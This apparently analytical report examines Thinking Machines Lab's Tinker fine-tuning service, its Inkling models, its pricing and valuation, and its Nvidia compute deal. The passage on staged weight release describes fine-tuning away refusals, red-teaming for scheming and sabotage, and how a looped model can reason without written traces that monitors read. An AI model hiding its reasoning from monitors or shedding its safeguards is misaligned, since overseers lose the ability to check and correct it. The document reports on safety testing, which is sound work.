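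Training needs extra memory for every number it adjusts, and LoRA removes most of that extra memory. The full model still has to process every example, so the cost of training falls by much less than 99%. LoRA also suits a shared service because several customers can use one copy of the original model at the same time, each with a separate add-on.

This saving limits the changes LoRA can make. In the table, for example, the bottom row of changes has to be exactly twice the top row. Using more columns and rows loosens the restriction, but a small add-on can still have too little capacity for what the model needs to learn. LoRA is therefore better suited to teaching a model a style or a narrow skill than a large body of new facts.

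### What a job costs

Tinker charges by the token, a word or piece of a word. The price list in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* has separate rates for reading input, generating output and training. These were the rates for some of its models in mid-November 2026, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Developer | Input | Output | Training | Training on 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
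| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | $0.30 | $1.00 | $1.50 | $150 |
| Inkling-Small | Thinking Machines | $0.58 | $1.44 | $1.73 | $173 |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | $1.87 | $4.68 | $5.61 | $561 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | $0.70 | $5.60 | $4.10 | $410 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Alibaba | $1.65 | $7.50 | $6.60 | $660 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | $6.00 | $25.00 | $32.00 | $3,200 |

The Kimi rates are for training examples of up to about 256,000 tokens each, and the others are for examples of up to 64,000. Longer examples cost more. The rate for Inkling 2 Small doubles to $3.00 for them, so the $150 job would cost $300.

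The 100 million tokens include repeats, so a company with 20 million tokens of customer-service conversations would reach that total by training on them five times. Reinforcement learning costs more because the model first has to generate the attempts it trains on. If Inkling 2 Small generates 100 million tokens and then trains on them, the total is $100 + $150 = $250, plus the cost of reading the prompts.

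*Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) finds Tinker cheap for short experiments and large models, but two to four times as expensive as renting GPUs directly for small models that customers could train themselves. Huynh wrote it for Beam, a cloud company with an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion makes sense. Customers who rent GPUs by the hour pay for idle time, and a large model needs many GPUs. A small model fits on one, so Tinker saves the customer much less work.

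These are small sums for an individual project, and engineers' time will often cost more than the computing. That makes Tinker easy to try, but it also means the company needs a great many customers, or a few very heavy users, to earn much from it.

### Who uses it

Tinker's first known users were researchers. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Thinking Machines Unveils ‘Tinker’ to Cut AI Training Costs* names groups at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Their projects included proving mathematical theorems and solving chemistry problems. This early use is good evidence that specialists found Tinker useful, but Tinker had a waitlist and was free at the time, so there is little evidence here of what businesses will pay.

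The company opened Tinker to everyone in December 2025. It also let users send test prompts to a model during training and added larger models, such as Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

### The Inkling models

Thinking Machines released Inkling, its first model, on 15 July 2026. It has 975 billion parameters, and the company trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. In its launch post, the company acknowledges that Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed," and recommends it as a base for customization. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) also found the company more focused on customization than on beating OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks.

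Inkling is the company's own model, but the final phase of its training used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Axios. Its design borrows less from other models. Raschka, a researcher who writes about the architecture of language models, puts Inkling in the same size class as Kimi K2.5 but points out several features uncommon in such models, including a different way of tracking word order.

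Inkling-Small followed about two weeks later, on 30 July. It has 276 billion parameters, performed about as well as Inkling, and is much cheaper to run. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) reports a score of 31.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 29.7% for Inkling. Inkling kept an advantage in factual knowledge. The smaller model began training later, on an improved mix of data, and was trained partly using Inkling's feedback on its answers.

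Inkling 2 Small, introduced on 5 November, has 594 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Inkling-Small. Its training included reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. For many of these, an AI grader judged the model's approach as well as whether its code worked. Thinking Machines Lab says it also let programmers try early versions under the name Fledge-Alpha.

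The newest model, Inkling 2 Mini, came out on 20 November and is much smaller, with 26.4 billion parameters. It needs about 20 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a good laptop. Constantin (2026) reports in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* that the company made it by removing two-thirds of the experts, the component networks described below, and then retraining the model on a trillion tokens from a larger internal Inkling. The model passes each token through its middle layers three times, which adds computation without requiring more memory. In the company's tests, a version without this looping was 7.5% cheaper to train but needed 140% more computing to match it in use.

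### Why active parameters matter

The Inkling models use a design called mixture of experts. Much of each layer consists of many small networks, the experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them to process each token. The model therefore uses only some of its parameters, called the active parameters, for each token, while an ordinary, or dense, model uses all of them. Inkling 2 Small has 17 billion active parameters, less than 3% of its total.

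Thinking Machines estimates the computing behind an answer as follows:

**computing operations = 2 × active parameters × tokens generated**

For each token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Inkling, with 41 billion active parameters, needs about 82 billion operations per token. Inkling 2 Small needs 34 billion, and Inkling-Small, with 12 billion active parameters, needs 24 billion.

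Each answer uses only a small part of the model, but the inactive parameters must stay in memory because the router may select any of them next. *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, published by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives Inkling's memory requirement as 2 terabytes, or 600 gigabytes in a compressed version. That is far more than an ordinary office computer has. A single customer often can't keep such a model busy, but a host with many customers can, which is a reason to pay for a service like Tinker even when the weights are free.

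According to the price list, Tinker prices these models by active parameters, but other factors must also affect the price. Inkling 2 Small and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B both have 17 billion active parameters, yet training the Alibaba model costs 4.4 times as much. Thinking Machines may run its own model more efficiently, or accept a smaller profit on it to attract customers. It has not published its costs, so outsiders can't tell which.

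### Independent results

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Intelligence Index. Inkling 2 Small scored 31, 18 points more than Inkling-Small, according to the company's *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026).

The Index has become much harder since the summer. In July, Inkling scored 41 and Inkling-Small scored 40, according to Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026). By November, the same Inkling-Small scored 13 on version 5.0.1. The company's models have improved a great deal, even though Inkling 2 Small's 31 on the new scale is lower than Inkling's 41 on the old one.

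| Model | Release (2026) | Total parameters | Active parameters | July score | November score | Cost per Index task in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July | 975 billion | 41 billion | 41 | – | – |
| Inkling-Small | 30 July | 276 billion | 12 billion | 40 | 13 | $0.20 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 594 billion | 17 billion | – | 31 | $1.18 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November | 26.4 billion | 3.4 billion | – | 20 | $0.59 |

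The gains are largest on work that takes many steps. Inkling 2 Small scored 46% on a task-automation test, compared with 5% for Inkling-Small, and met 50% of the requirements in a set of long business assignments, up from 20%. It also gives fewer false answers to factual questions, mainly because it attempts 53% of them, down from 77%. Its accuracy on those questions rose only from 32% to 34%.

The improved model, Inkling 2 Small, costs nearly six times as much per task as Inkling-Small and writes about four times as many tokens (150,000 against 37,000). By the formula above, writing them takes 5.7 times as much computing (2 × 17 billion × 150,000 against 2 × 12 billion × 37,000). At $1.00 per million tokens, the output accounts for only 15 cents of the $1.18 cost per task. Most of the rest is presumably for input, since a model working through a long task repeatedly rereads its instructions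 and earlier steps.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 65 on the same Index, so Inkling 2 Small is a long way behind the best closed models. The two models' scores almost certainly come from the same version of the Index, as the scale seems not to have changed between early November and 20 November. Qwen3.8 27B and Nanbeige4.3-33B both scored 20 on version 5 at the start of that period and still had that score in Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), published at the end of it.

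Cheaper models are a fairer comparison for Inkling 2 Small. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at its high setting, also scored 31 but cost $7.77 per task, more than six times as much. Inkling 2 Small compares less well with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which scored 28 for 15 cents per task, about an eighth of the cost. Luna also beat Inkling 2 Mini by eight points at a quarter of the price. A customer who wants a cheap general-purpose model and doesn't need to own or modify it would do better with Luna.

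The strongest competition among open models is Chinese. Inkling 2 Small doesn't come first in any of the six coding and research benchmarks in the company's own table. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, a model of almost the same size, beats it in four of the five where both have a score. Artificial Analysis expected Inkling 2 Small to become the highest-scoring open model developed outside China once its weights were released, which could matter to a bank or government agency that won't use Chinese models.

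### Releasing weights in stages

A company that only hosts a model can monitor how people use it, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. It loses these powers once others have the weights. Thinking Machines uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute a model. Hugging Face's *Inkling* is the page for an independent copy whose operator adds no restrictions of its own, and that copy would remain if Thinking Machines deleted its original.

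Owners of a copy can also fine-tune away the model's refusals to help with dangerous requests. The company therefore doesn't count refusals as a lasting safeguard, according to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which it published at the end of July 2026. The post proposes to widen access in stages:

- selected users, such as people who defend computer systems, get early access to a hosted model
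- the public gets access while the company monitors use
- customers can fine-tune the model on the company's machines, through a service like Tinker
- anyone can download the weights.

A model may stop at any stage if the evidence doesn't support going further. The early stages are meant to give defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use the model without restrictions.

The company tested Inkling and Inkling-Small itself and gave four outside organizations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including on suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, to find out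 what someone could do after removing the safeguards.

The company concluded that the two models were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of open models already available. It was right to test a version without refusals, since an attacker would use that version. But the outside testers' findings come from the company's own summary, which compares the models only with what other developers have already released. If every developer uses that standard, the least cautious one sets the level for all of them. The standard also becomes less useful as a model approaches the most capable in the field, because there are fewer comparable models. The company accepts in its post that its approach will have to change, but does not say what evidence should allow a model to move from one stage to the next.

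Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found Thinking Machines' model card, the document that describes a model and its tests, much shorter than usual for an American lab. The *Inkling Model Card* does cover some risks of everyday use, including flattery, manipulation and encouraging users' delusions.

Inkling 2 Small was the first model to launch under the published policy. The company launched it as a hosted model on 5 November and planned to release the weights the following week, after external safety testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Artificial Analysis listed the release date as unconfirmed. It is unclear what the testers found, or whether the weights came out on schedule. The testers' July findings cover two far less capable models, so they can't be assumed to apply to this one.

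One week is also a short time for a stage meant to let defenders prepare. A week is enough to complete a set of tests, but organizations often take longer to fix a weakness they already know about.

The company made Inkling 2 Mini's weights available on the first day, without the waiting period. This is consistent with the policy if the company judged that such a small model added little risk. The model's looping could also make it harder to monitor, because developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning they write out, and a looped model can do more of its reasoning without writing anything.

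The company tested this on a research version of the model with an adjustable number of loops, according to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026). Without written reasoning, the model could handle tasks that take a person about 16 seconds when it made one pass through the looped layers, and about 37 seconds when it made three. These are still short tasks, but their length more than doubled with two extra passes. The model's written reasoning became shorter but remained readable, and the model did not become more likely to sabotage tasks. The company has released the adjustable version for other researchers to study.

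### Does giving models away make business sense?

Sacra's *Thinking Machines monetizes open weights* describes how the lab intends to turn free users into customers. Developers try the weights themselves, then pay for hosted training and support when they need reliable computing or a model adapted to their own data. Sacra adds that this works only if the lab builds the paid business before open weights become a commodity.

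Free weights also make Tinker less risky to buy. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model usually depends on its developer to keep running it at an acceptable price. Tinker's customers can download what they have trained and, if the original model is open, run it on their own machines or with another host. Some customers will leave this way, but the option also attracts customers who would not have signed up without it.

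The drawback is that rivals can sell the same model without having paid to train it, so Thinking Machines can't charge much more than they do. LLM Reference, a price-comparison site, lists Inkling at $1.87 per million input tokens and $4.68 per million output tokens on Tinker, but at $1.00 and $4.05 from Baseten, another host. Thinking Machines now also offers a compressed version of Inkling through a separate hosted service, at the same prices as Baseten.

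Thinking Machines charges $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output on Inkling-Small, while Vercel's *Inkling Small* starts at $0.45 for input and $1.20 for output. But Thinking Machines' hosted service was still in beta in mid-November, and anyone who wanted to run a commercial product on it had to join a waitlist.

Heavy users can rent the hardware themselves. Hugging Face's *Model Catalog* offers eight Nvidia chips with a compressed version of Inkling for $40 an hour. At Baseten's output price, $40 buys about 9.9 million tokens, so renting is cheaper only for customers who generate more than that every hour, or about 2,700 tokens a second. Counting input charges would lower the threshold. Few companies need that much, but hosts would most like to keep the ones that do.

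One host, Doubleword, has dropped Inkling. Its notice, *Inkling*, says it shut the model down on 30 October, three and a half months after the model's release, and recommends one of Nvidia's models instead. The notice gives no reason, but low demand is a plausible one. By then Inkling-Small offered similar performance at a much lower price, and a week later Inkling 2 Small was available on Tinker at about a quarter of Inkling's price for training. Models become outdated quickly whether or not their weights are open, but a developer that gives the weights away has fewer ways to recover the cost of training before that happens.

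Tinker could exist without Inkling, since most of the models on its price list come from Alibaba, Nvidia, DeepSeek and other developers. Thinking Machines still benefits from owning a model family because other developers can stop publishing their weights, and many of the strongest open models are Chinese, which rules them out for some customers. The company can also design its models for Tinker and price them to attract customers, as it may be doing with Inkling 2 Small.

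Giving models away therefore makes more sense as a way to sell training than as a way to sell hosting. Running a finished model is a similar service from any provider, and Inkling's prices show how little room that leaves for a markup. Training a large mixture-of-experts model is harder to do alone, so customers have more reason to pay a specialist. But training on Tinker is cheap, so the company would need a very large volume of it to earn substantial revenue. To take in $100 million from training Inkling 2 Small at $1.50 per million tokens, it would have to process about 67 trillion tokens, roughly one and a half times as many as it used to train Inkling.

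## What the company's revenue implies about the price

Thinking Machines had at least a few hundred million dollars in annualized revenue in early September 2026, according to PYMNTS, which cited a report by The Information. A pre-money valuation of $40 billion is 133 times revenue if the figure is $300 million, or 80 times if it is $500 million. Fireworks and Modal, which are in a similar business, raised money in 2026 at less than 18 times revenue.

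### How firm the revenue figure is

Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information put annualized revenue in the hundreds of millions, while a different source told TechCrunch that revenue was more than $100 million. The Next Web combines the two into a valuation of roughly 80 to 400 times revenue. The top of that range is hard to defend because it assumes revenue of exactly $100 million, and both reports give a higher figure. The two reports may be consistent, since revenue of $300 million, for example, would fit both. Revenue of $200–500 million, or a multiple of 80 to 200, fits them better than the full range.

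RuntimeWire cautioned that the figure came from people close to the business and that nobody had audited it. It is also unclear how the company calculated the figure. If the company multiplied one month's sales by 12, $300 million a year would mean it sold $25 million that month.

Tinker opened to everyone only in December 2025, so the company's total revenue so far is probably much less than $300 million. If monthly revenue rose in a straight line from zero in December to $25 million in August, the company would have taken in about $113 million. The $40 billion valuation would be more than 350 times that.

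Tinker's prices are low enough that $25 million would cover about 45,000 Inkling training jobs of 100 million tokens each at list price. Some of the revenue may therefore come from large contracts for something beyond ordinary training jobs.

*One Year of Tinker* (2026), an October post by Thinking Machines Lab, gives no revenue or customer count. The company has not published its costs, margins or contract lengths either. According to the post, customers have trained models for tasks such as financial judgment and hardware design.

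Realiteti's *Mira Murati drejt një tjetër suksesi* (2026), an Albanian-language account of Business Insider's November report, gives the price but not revenue. The September revenue figure was therefore still the latest in early December, and it may well be out of date. Cognition, which makes the AI coding agent Devin, nearly doubled its revenue in 15 weeks that summer. At that pace, $300 million in early September would have grown to about $500 million by early December.

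### How other companies compare

Fireworks is the closest comparison. It lets businesses fine-tune open models on their own data and then runs the tuned models for them. It raised $1.5 billion at a $17.5 billion valuation in July 2026, when its annualized revenue had just passed $1 billion, according to a Fireworks press release (2026).

Modal rents out GPUs for training and running models. Its business grew more than 15 times in a year, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn*. The French company Mistral is a closer match for the Inkling side of Thinking Machines, since it also builds open models. Its annualized revenue was above $400 million in February, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*. CTech's *Mistral raises $3.5 billion at $24 billion valuation* says Mistral is on track for $1 billion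 in annual recurring revenue, and Howcroft and Landauro of Reuters report that the company expects to reach that figure by the end of the year.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the two largest labs. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) puts OpenAI's net annualized revenue at $50 billion. Anthropic went public on 19 November and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026), or $68 billion annualized.

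| Company | Valuation (2026) | Annualized revenue | Recent growth | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | $40 billion, in talks | $300–500 million, assumed | Unknown | 80–133 |
| Cognition | $48 billion, September | Almost $900 million | 1.8 times in 15 weeks | About 53 |
| Anthropic | $1.75 trillion, November | $68 billion | 12 times in a year | About 26 |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion, November | $50 billion | 1.8 times in a year | 25 |
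| Mistral | $24 billion | $1 billion, expected by year-end | 2.5 times, February to year-end | 24 |
| Fireworks | $17.5 billion, July | Over $1 billion | 5 times in a year | Under 17.5 |
| Modal | $15.75 billion, October | Over $1 billion | Over 15 times in a year | Under 16 |

These multiples are only roughly comparable, but adjusting for the differences would not come close to closing the gap. Some of the valuations probably include the new money. Including it would value Thinking Machines at $45 billion after a $5 billion round, or 90 to 150 times revenue. Mistral's multiple is based on revenue it has not yet reached. Anthropic's changes daily, and was about 32 by 4 December, when Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put the shares about 45% above their offer price.

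Accel led Modal's round in October, about six weeks after the first reports of Accel's talks with Thinking Machines. It would be paying five to eight times as much per dollar of revenue at Thinking Machines as it paid at Modal. At Fireworks' multiple of 17.5 times revenue, $300–500 million in revenue would support a valuation of only $5–9 billion. Accel must expect much faster growth or be paying mostly for something other than the current business.

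Investors have been willing to pay comparable prices, relative to revenue, for Cognition, another fast-growing company. According to The Next Web's *Cognition’s valuation doubled in 15 weeks*, Cognition sold shares at about 53 times revenue in both May and September, so its price rose only as fast as its reported revenue. Dina (2026), in *Cognition weighs new funding round at a $70bn to $80bn valuation*, reports that it had offers at $70–80 billion by late October. That is 78 to 89 times its September revenue, though its revenue had probably grown by then.

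### What growth and margins change

At a valuation of $40 billion, a multiple of 25 requires annualized revenue of $1.6 billion, or 5.3 times $300 million. How long that takes depends on the growth rate:

**months needed = 12 × log(growth needed) ÷ log(growth factor per year)**

The table applies the yearly growth of three of the companies above.

| Revenue now | Growth needed | At OpenAI's rate (1.77 times a year) | At Fireworks' rate (5 times) | At Modal's rate (15 times) |
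|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 8 times | 44 months | 16 months | 9 months |
| $300 million | 5.3 times | 35 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| $500 million | 3.2 times | 24 months | 9 months | 5 months |

A year of growth like Fireworks' would bring the multiple down to a less extreme 25 or so, but the new investors would have made nothing by then. They are buying into a company valued at $45 billion including their money, so at a multiple of 25 it needs revenue of $1.8 billion for them to break even. For them to double their money, it needs $3.6 billion, or 12 times $300 million, and more if it issues further shares.

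Thinking Machines went from a free product in October 2025 to hundreds of millions of dollars in annualized revenue in under a year. But growth from almost nothing is a poor predictor of the next year's growth, and even very successful companies slow down. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 47% in the third, according to Fortune.

Growth alone also can't explain the differences between multiples. Modal grew far faster than OpenAI but sold its shares at a lower multiple. Part of the reason may be gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. At a 70% margin on $300 million in revenue, Thinking Machines would have $210 million left for research, staff and eventual profit, and $40 billion is 190 times that. At a 30% margin, it would have $90 million left, and the multiple would be 444.

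Tinker's margin is probably closer to Modal's and Fireworks's than to a traditional software company's, because every job uses expensive chips. Modal and Fireworks each pay more than 20 suppliers for computing capacity out of their revenue. Investors may also think that a large lab with its own leading models can keep customers more easily than a company that rents out computing power.

### Laboratories with little or no revenue

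Revenue multiples can't help value companies that don't sell anything yet. Flapping Airplanes had nothing on sale when it raised money in October. Stanciuc calls it one of a growing group of "neolabs," startups that put research before products.

Mirendil, which is building AI agents to do the work of a research lab, raised $1 billion in November, five months after its launch. It disclosed neither its revenue nor its new valuation (Rojas, 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*). Physical Intelligence, which makes AI software for robots, is in talks at a $20 billion valuation and has no revenue yet (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*).

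| Company | Staff | Product | Revenue | New money | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flapping Airplanes | – | None on sale | – | $1 billion | $6 billion |
| Mirendil | 20 at launch in June | Lor, a platform for AI research | None disclosed | $1 billion | Undisclosed; $5 billion in September talks |
| Physical Intelligence | – | Robot models, in beta | None | At least $1 billion, in talks | About $20 billion, in talks |
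| Thinking Machines | About 150 in May | Tinker and the Inkling models | A few hundred million dollars, annualized | $5 billion, in talks | $40 billion, in talks |

Thinking Machines' valuation works out to about $267 million per employee, and Mirendil's to $250 million. Both companies have probably hired since those counts, which would make the true figures lower. Fireworks had roughly 200 employees in July, according to Quartz (2026), or about $88 million each. Modal, with more than 200, comes to less than $80 million. By this crude measure, Thinking Machines is priced much more like a research lab than a cloud company.

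Thinking Machines is a bit of both, so it is fair to add the two values. Its current revenue is worth $5–9 billion at Fireworks' multiple. Valuing its research team as highly as the whole of Physical Intelligence would add $20 billion, for a total of $25–29 billion. Investors would still be paying $11–15 billion more, presumably for growth beyond what Fireworks' investors expected of Fireworks. The $20 billion is also generous, because Physical Intelligence works in a different field and was still negotiating its own price.

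### The arguments for and against

The commercial case for Thinking Machines depends on businesses wanting their own models. In its October post, the company argues that few businesses customized models because the tools were poor, not because customization had little value. It says some customers have since trained models that beat the leading general ones at their tasks. Lin Qiao, the chief executive of Fireworks, likewise expects companies to build on knowledge that only they have. Gavin Baker of Atreides Management, which co-led Fireworks' funding round, thinks customers will increasingly use open and closed models together.

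Qiao and Baker have an obvious interest in this view, but Fireworks' fivefold growth supports it. Fireworks says 95% of the tokens it serves come from specialized models. But this is evidence of demand in the market as a whole, and Thinking Machines has to share that market with Fireworks, which probably has at least twice its revenue at less than half the valuation. Modal also plans to launch more products for training and fine-tuning, so Accel would own shares in two companies competing for some of the same customers.

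Falling prices also worry sceptics. Thinking Machines says it has made Tinker cheaper to run and passed the savings on to customers. If it halves a price, it has to sell twice as much to earn the same revenue. Qiao told CNBC that Fireworks costs customers five to ten times less than a closed model of equal quality. That is a good reason to switch, but it also attracts customers who will switch again for a lower price.

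Fireworks reports that its revenue grew fivefold while the number of tokens it served each day rose from 15 trillion to more than 40 trillion, so its revenue per token nearly doubled. This suggests that revenue per token need not fall as computing gets cheaper. Customers may have moved to larger models or bought more training. Thinking Machines could benefit from the same trend, but it has not published the figures that would show whether it does.

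One argument for the price is that researchers are scarce, so a team able to train a large model from scratch is very hard to assemble. According to Realiteti, Meta and OpenAI offer large pay packages to attract such people, and a company that already employs them has something its rivals want. But it can't stop them from leaving, and about a third of the early team had left by May.

Skilled researchers may also become less scarce. Mirendil says that one researcher, working with AI agents, trained a model from scratch in three and a half months for less than $10 million in computing. The agents wrote more than 99% of the code. If that approach works for larger models, it would partly answer sceptics' complaint about training costs, but it would also let more competitors build what Thinking Machines has built. One lab's result is limited evidence, and Thinking Machines plans to spend much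 more, with at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems. The Next Web warns that this means competing with far richer companies for chips, power and data-centre space.

Amir Efrati of The Information thinks the price is especially high as a multiple of revenue, and The Next Web calls any multiple in its range "steep." The figures support both views. The company could grow enough to justify a $40 billion valuation, but it would have to grow about as fast as the best of its peers for investors just to break even in a year.

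A sale could reward them sooner. SpaceX made its $60 billion takeover of the coding company Cursor official in June and approached Cognition within days of that deal. A large technology company might pay a similar premium for Thinking Machines' team, models and customers, whatever its revenue. Meta was interested enough to hold talks with the company earlier, but they didn't lead to a deal.

Even a disappointing sale might not hurt the new investors much. The terms of their shares are not public, but suppose they put in $5 billion and receive the usual liquidation preference, ranking equally with earlier investors. They would get all their money back if the company sold, after debts, for at least $7 billion plus whatever Nvidia invested in March. At a sale price of $20 billion, their 11.1% would be worth only $2.2 billion, so they would take back the $5 billion instead, and founders and employees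 would bear much of the loss. With that protection, Accel could reasonably agree to a $40 billion valuation without believing that the whole company would sell for close to that much.

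## Nvidia's money and the cost of computing power

Nvidia owns shares in Thinking Machines and makes the chips the company runs on. If the new round goes ahead as reported in September, Nvidia will also supply about half the money. Thinking Machines will probably spend most of the round on computing, and much of that spending will reach Nvidia as payment for hardware.

### The partnership of March 2026

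On 10 March 2026, Nvidia and Thinking Machines announced a multi-year partnership to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. The industry measures AI data centres by the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Vera Rubin is Nvidia's newest generation of AI hardware, the successor to Blackwell. Thinking Machines plans to train its models and run its products on these systems, starting in early 2027.

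Thinking Machines Lab also says the partners will design systems for training and running models on Nvidia's hardware and try to give businesses and researchers wider access to open models. Nvidia bought its undisclosed stake at the same time.

It is unclear how binding the gigawatt commitment is. The announcement describes a partnership "to deploy" it, while according to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) the company "has committed to use" it. If Thinking Machines must pay for a gigawatt whether or not it has the customers, anyone buying shares now is buying into a company with a very large liability. If the gigawatt is a target, the company can stop at as much computing power as it can afford.

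### Who will build it, and when

The March announcement doesn't name an owner, lender or operator for the data centres. Nvidia is unlikely to run them, since its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in August on NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that it does not own a cloud. Thinking Machines could hardly buy a gigawatt of equipment itself, so it will most likely rent the equipment from another company.

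Other labs have secured computing power in different ways. Ineffable Intelligence, a London lab led by David Silver, gets its Vera Rubin chips through Google Cloud, according to Computer Weekly's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (2026). For OpenAI, Nvidia secured land, power and buildings at a SoftBank Energy campus, where the first stage should support 4.25 gigawatts. Nvidia has also arranged for six large investment firms, including Blackstone and KKR, to set up financing platforms meant to raise more than $500 billion for AI labs' infrastructure. Any of these arrangements could suit Thinking Machines, though lenders will want to know how a company with a few hundred million dollars in annualized revenue would pay for the computing power.

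An early 2027 start is possible because Nvidia began production shipments of Vera Rubin in August 2026. Nvidia expected Vera Rubin to bring in about 20% of data-centre revenue in the following quarter, or roughly $20 billion. That is enough for roughly half a gigawatt, shared among all of Nvidia's customers. Output should grow quickly, but Nvidia expects demand to exceed supply until at least January 2028. Thinking Machines is therefore likely to receive its gigawatt in pieces over several years, and it is not clear whether the first piece will arrive on time.

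A gigawatt is also a lot of capacity for such a small company. Nvidia expects all "neoclouds," newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to have a combined 8 gigawatts at the end of 2026. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments to Nvidia hardware total about 12 gigawatts.

### What a gigawatt costs

Kress put Nvidia's own sales at $40 billion per gigawatt of Vera Rubin, compared with $25 billion for Blackwell and about $18 billion for Hopper, Blackwell's predecessor. The $40 billion is what Nvidia could sell to a customer who buys its full range, including processors and networking equipment, so some customers will pay less.

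Land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment are extra. A common figure for the whole data centre, attributed to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is up to $50 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's part is now $40 billion of that, which leaves at most $10 billion for everything else, so the total could well be higher.

The cost is also likely to rise. According to SiliconANGLE, Huang said in August that Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt would go "higher," and put older general-purpose computing at only $3–5 billion per gigawatt. Memory chips have become much more expensive, and Nvidia will raise prices in the quarter starting around February 2027, just as Thinking Machines hopes to begin. The two companies may have agreed on prices in March, but neither has published any.

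Customers get more computing for the money. Nvidia says that Vera Rubin processes 30 times as much per megawatt as the last version of Blackwell. That figure is probably for the tasks that suit the new hardware best, but even a much smaller gain would let Thinking Machines do a lot of work with less than a gigawatt.

At $50 billion per gigawatt, the $1 billion in the first reports would pay for 2% of one gigawatt of data centres, and the $5–6 billion in later reports for 10–12%.

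### How long the money would last

A company that rents doesn't need the $50 billion at the start. The provider buys the equipment, usually with borrowed money, and recovers the cost from customers over several years. A rough yearly bill for one gigawatt looks like this:

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia equipment | $40 billion, replaced after five years | $8 billion |
| Land, buildings and power equipment | $10 billion, spread over 20 years | $0.5 billion |
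| Electricity | 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours at 8 cents each | $0.7 billion |
| Interest and the provider's profit | 10% a year on an average of $25 billion outstanding | $2.5 billion |
| **Total** | | **$11.7 billion** |

The lifetime of the chips matters most. If the provider expects to replace them after four years, the total rises to $13.7 billion.

Rental prices lead to a similar estimate. Hugging Face charges $40 an hour for eight Nvidia chips, or $5 an hour per chip. Nvidia says each generation of its systems at OpenAI's new site could include about 1.5 million GPUs. If that refers to the first 4.25 gigawatts, one gigawatt supports about 350,000 GPUs.

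**yearly rent = 350,000 chips × $5 × 8,760 hours = about $15 billion**

A customer this large would get a discount on the $5 price, but that price is probably for older chips, and Vera Rubin will cost more. A reasonable estimate for a full gigawatt is $12–15 billion a year, which is 40 to 50 times an annualized revenue of $300 million.

The next table shows how many months of rent each reported raise would cover. It leaves out salaries, revenue, the company's existing cash and its other computing contracts.

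| Capacity in use | Yearly rent | $1 billion lasts | $5 billion lasts | $6 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | $1.2–1.5 billion | 8–10 months | 40–50 months | 48–60 months |
| 250 megawatts | $3–3.75 billion | 3–4 months | 16–20 months | 19–24 months |
| 1 gigawatt | $12–15 billion | Up to 1 month | 4–5 months | 5–6 months |

The company will add capacity gradually. If it does so at a steady rate and reaches a gigawatt after three years, $5 billion would cover the first 17 to 19 months of rent. By then the company would be using about half a gigawatt and paying rent at a rate of $6–7 billion a year.

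Thinking Machines also can't spend the whole $5 billion on rent. Kress estimated that about 70% of the venture capital going into AI is spent on computing. At that rate, the company would have $3.5 billion for it, enough for 14 to 16 months of the same expansion. The reported round would therefore cover the start of the Nvidia deployment but not all of it. Thinking Machines would need far more revenue or another round, probably by 2028, and another round would dilute this round's investors.

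### The agreements with Google and Crusoe

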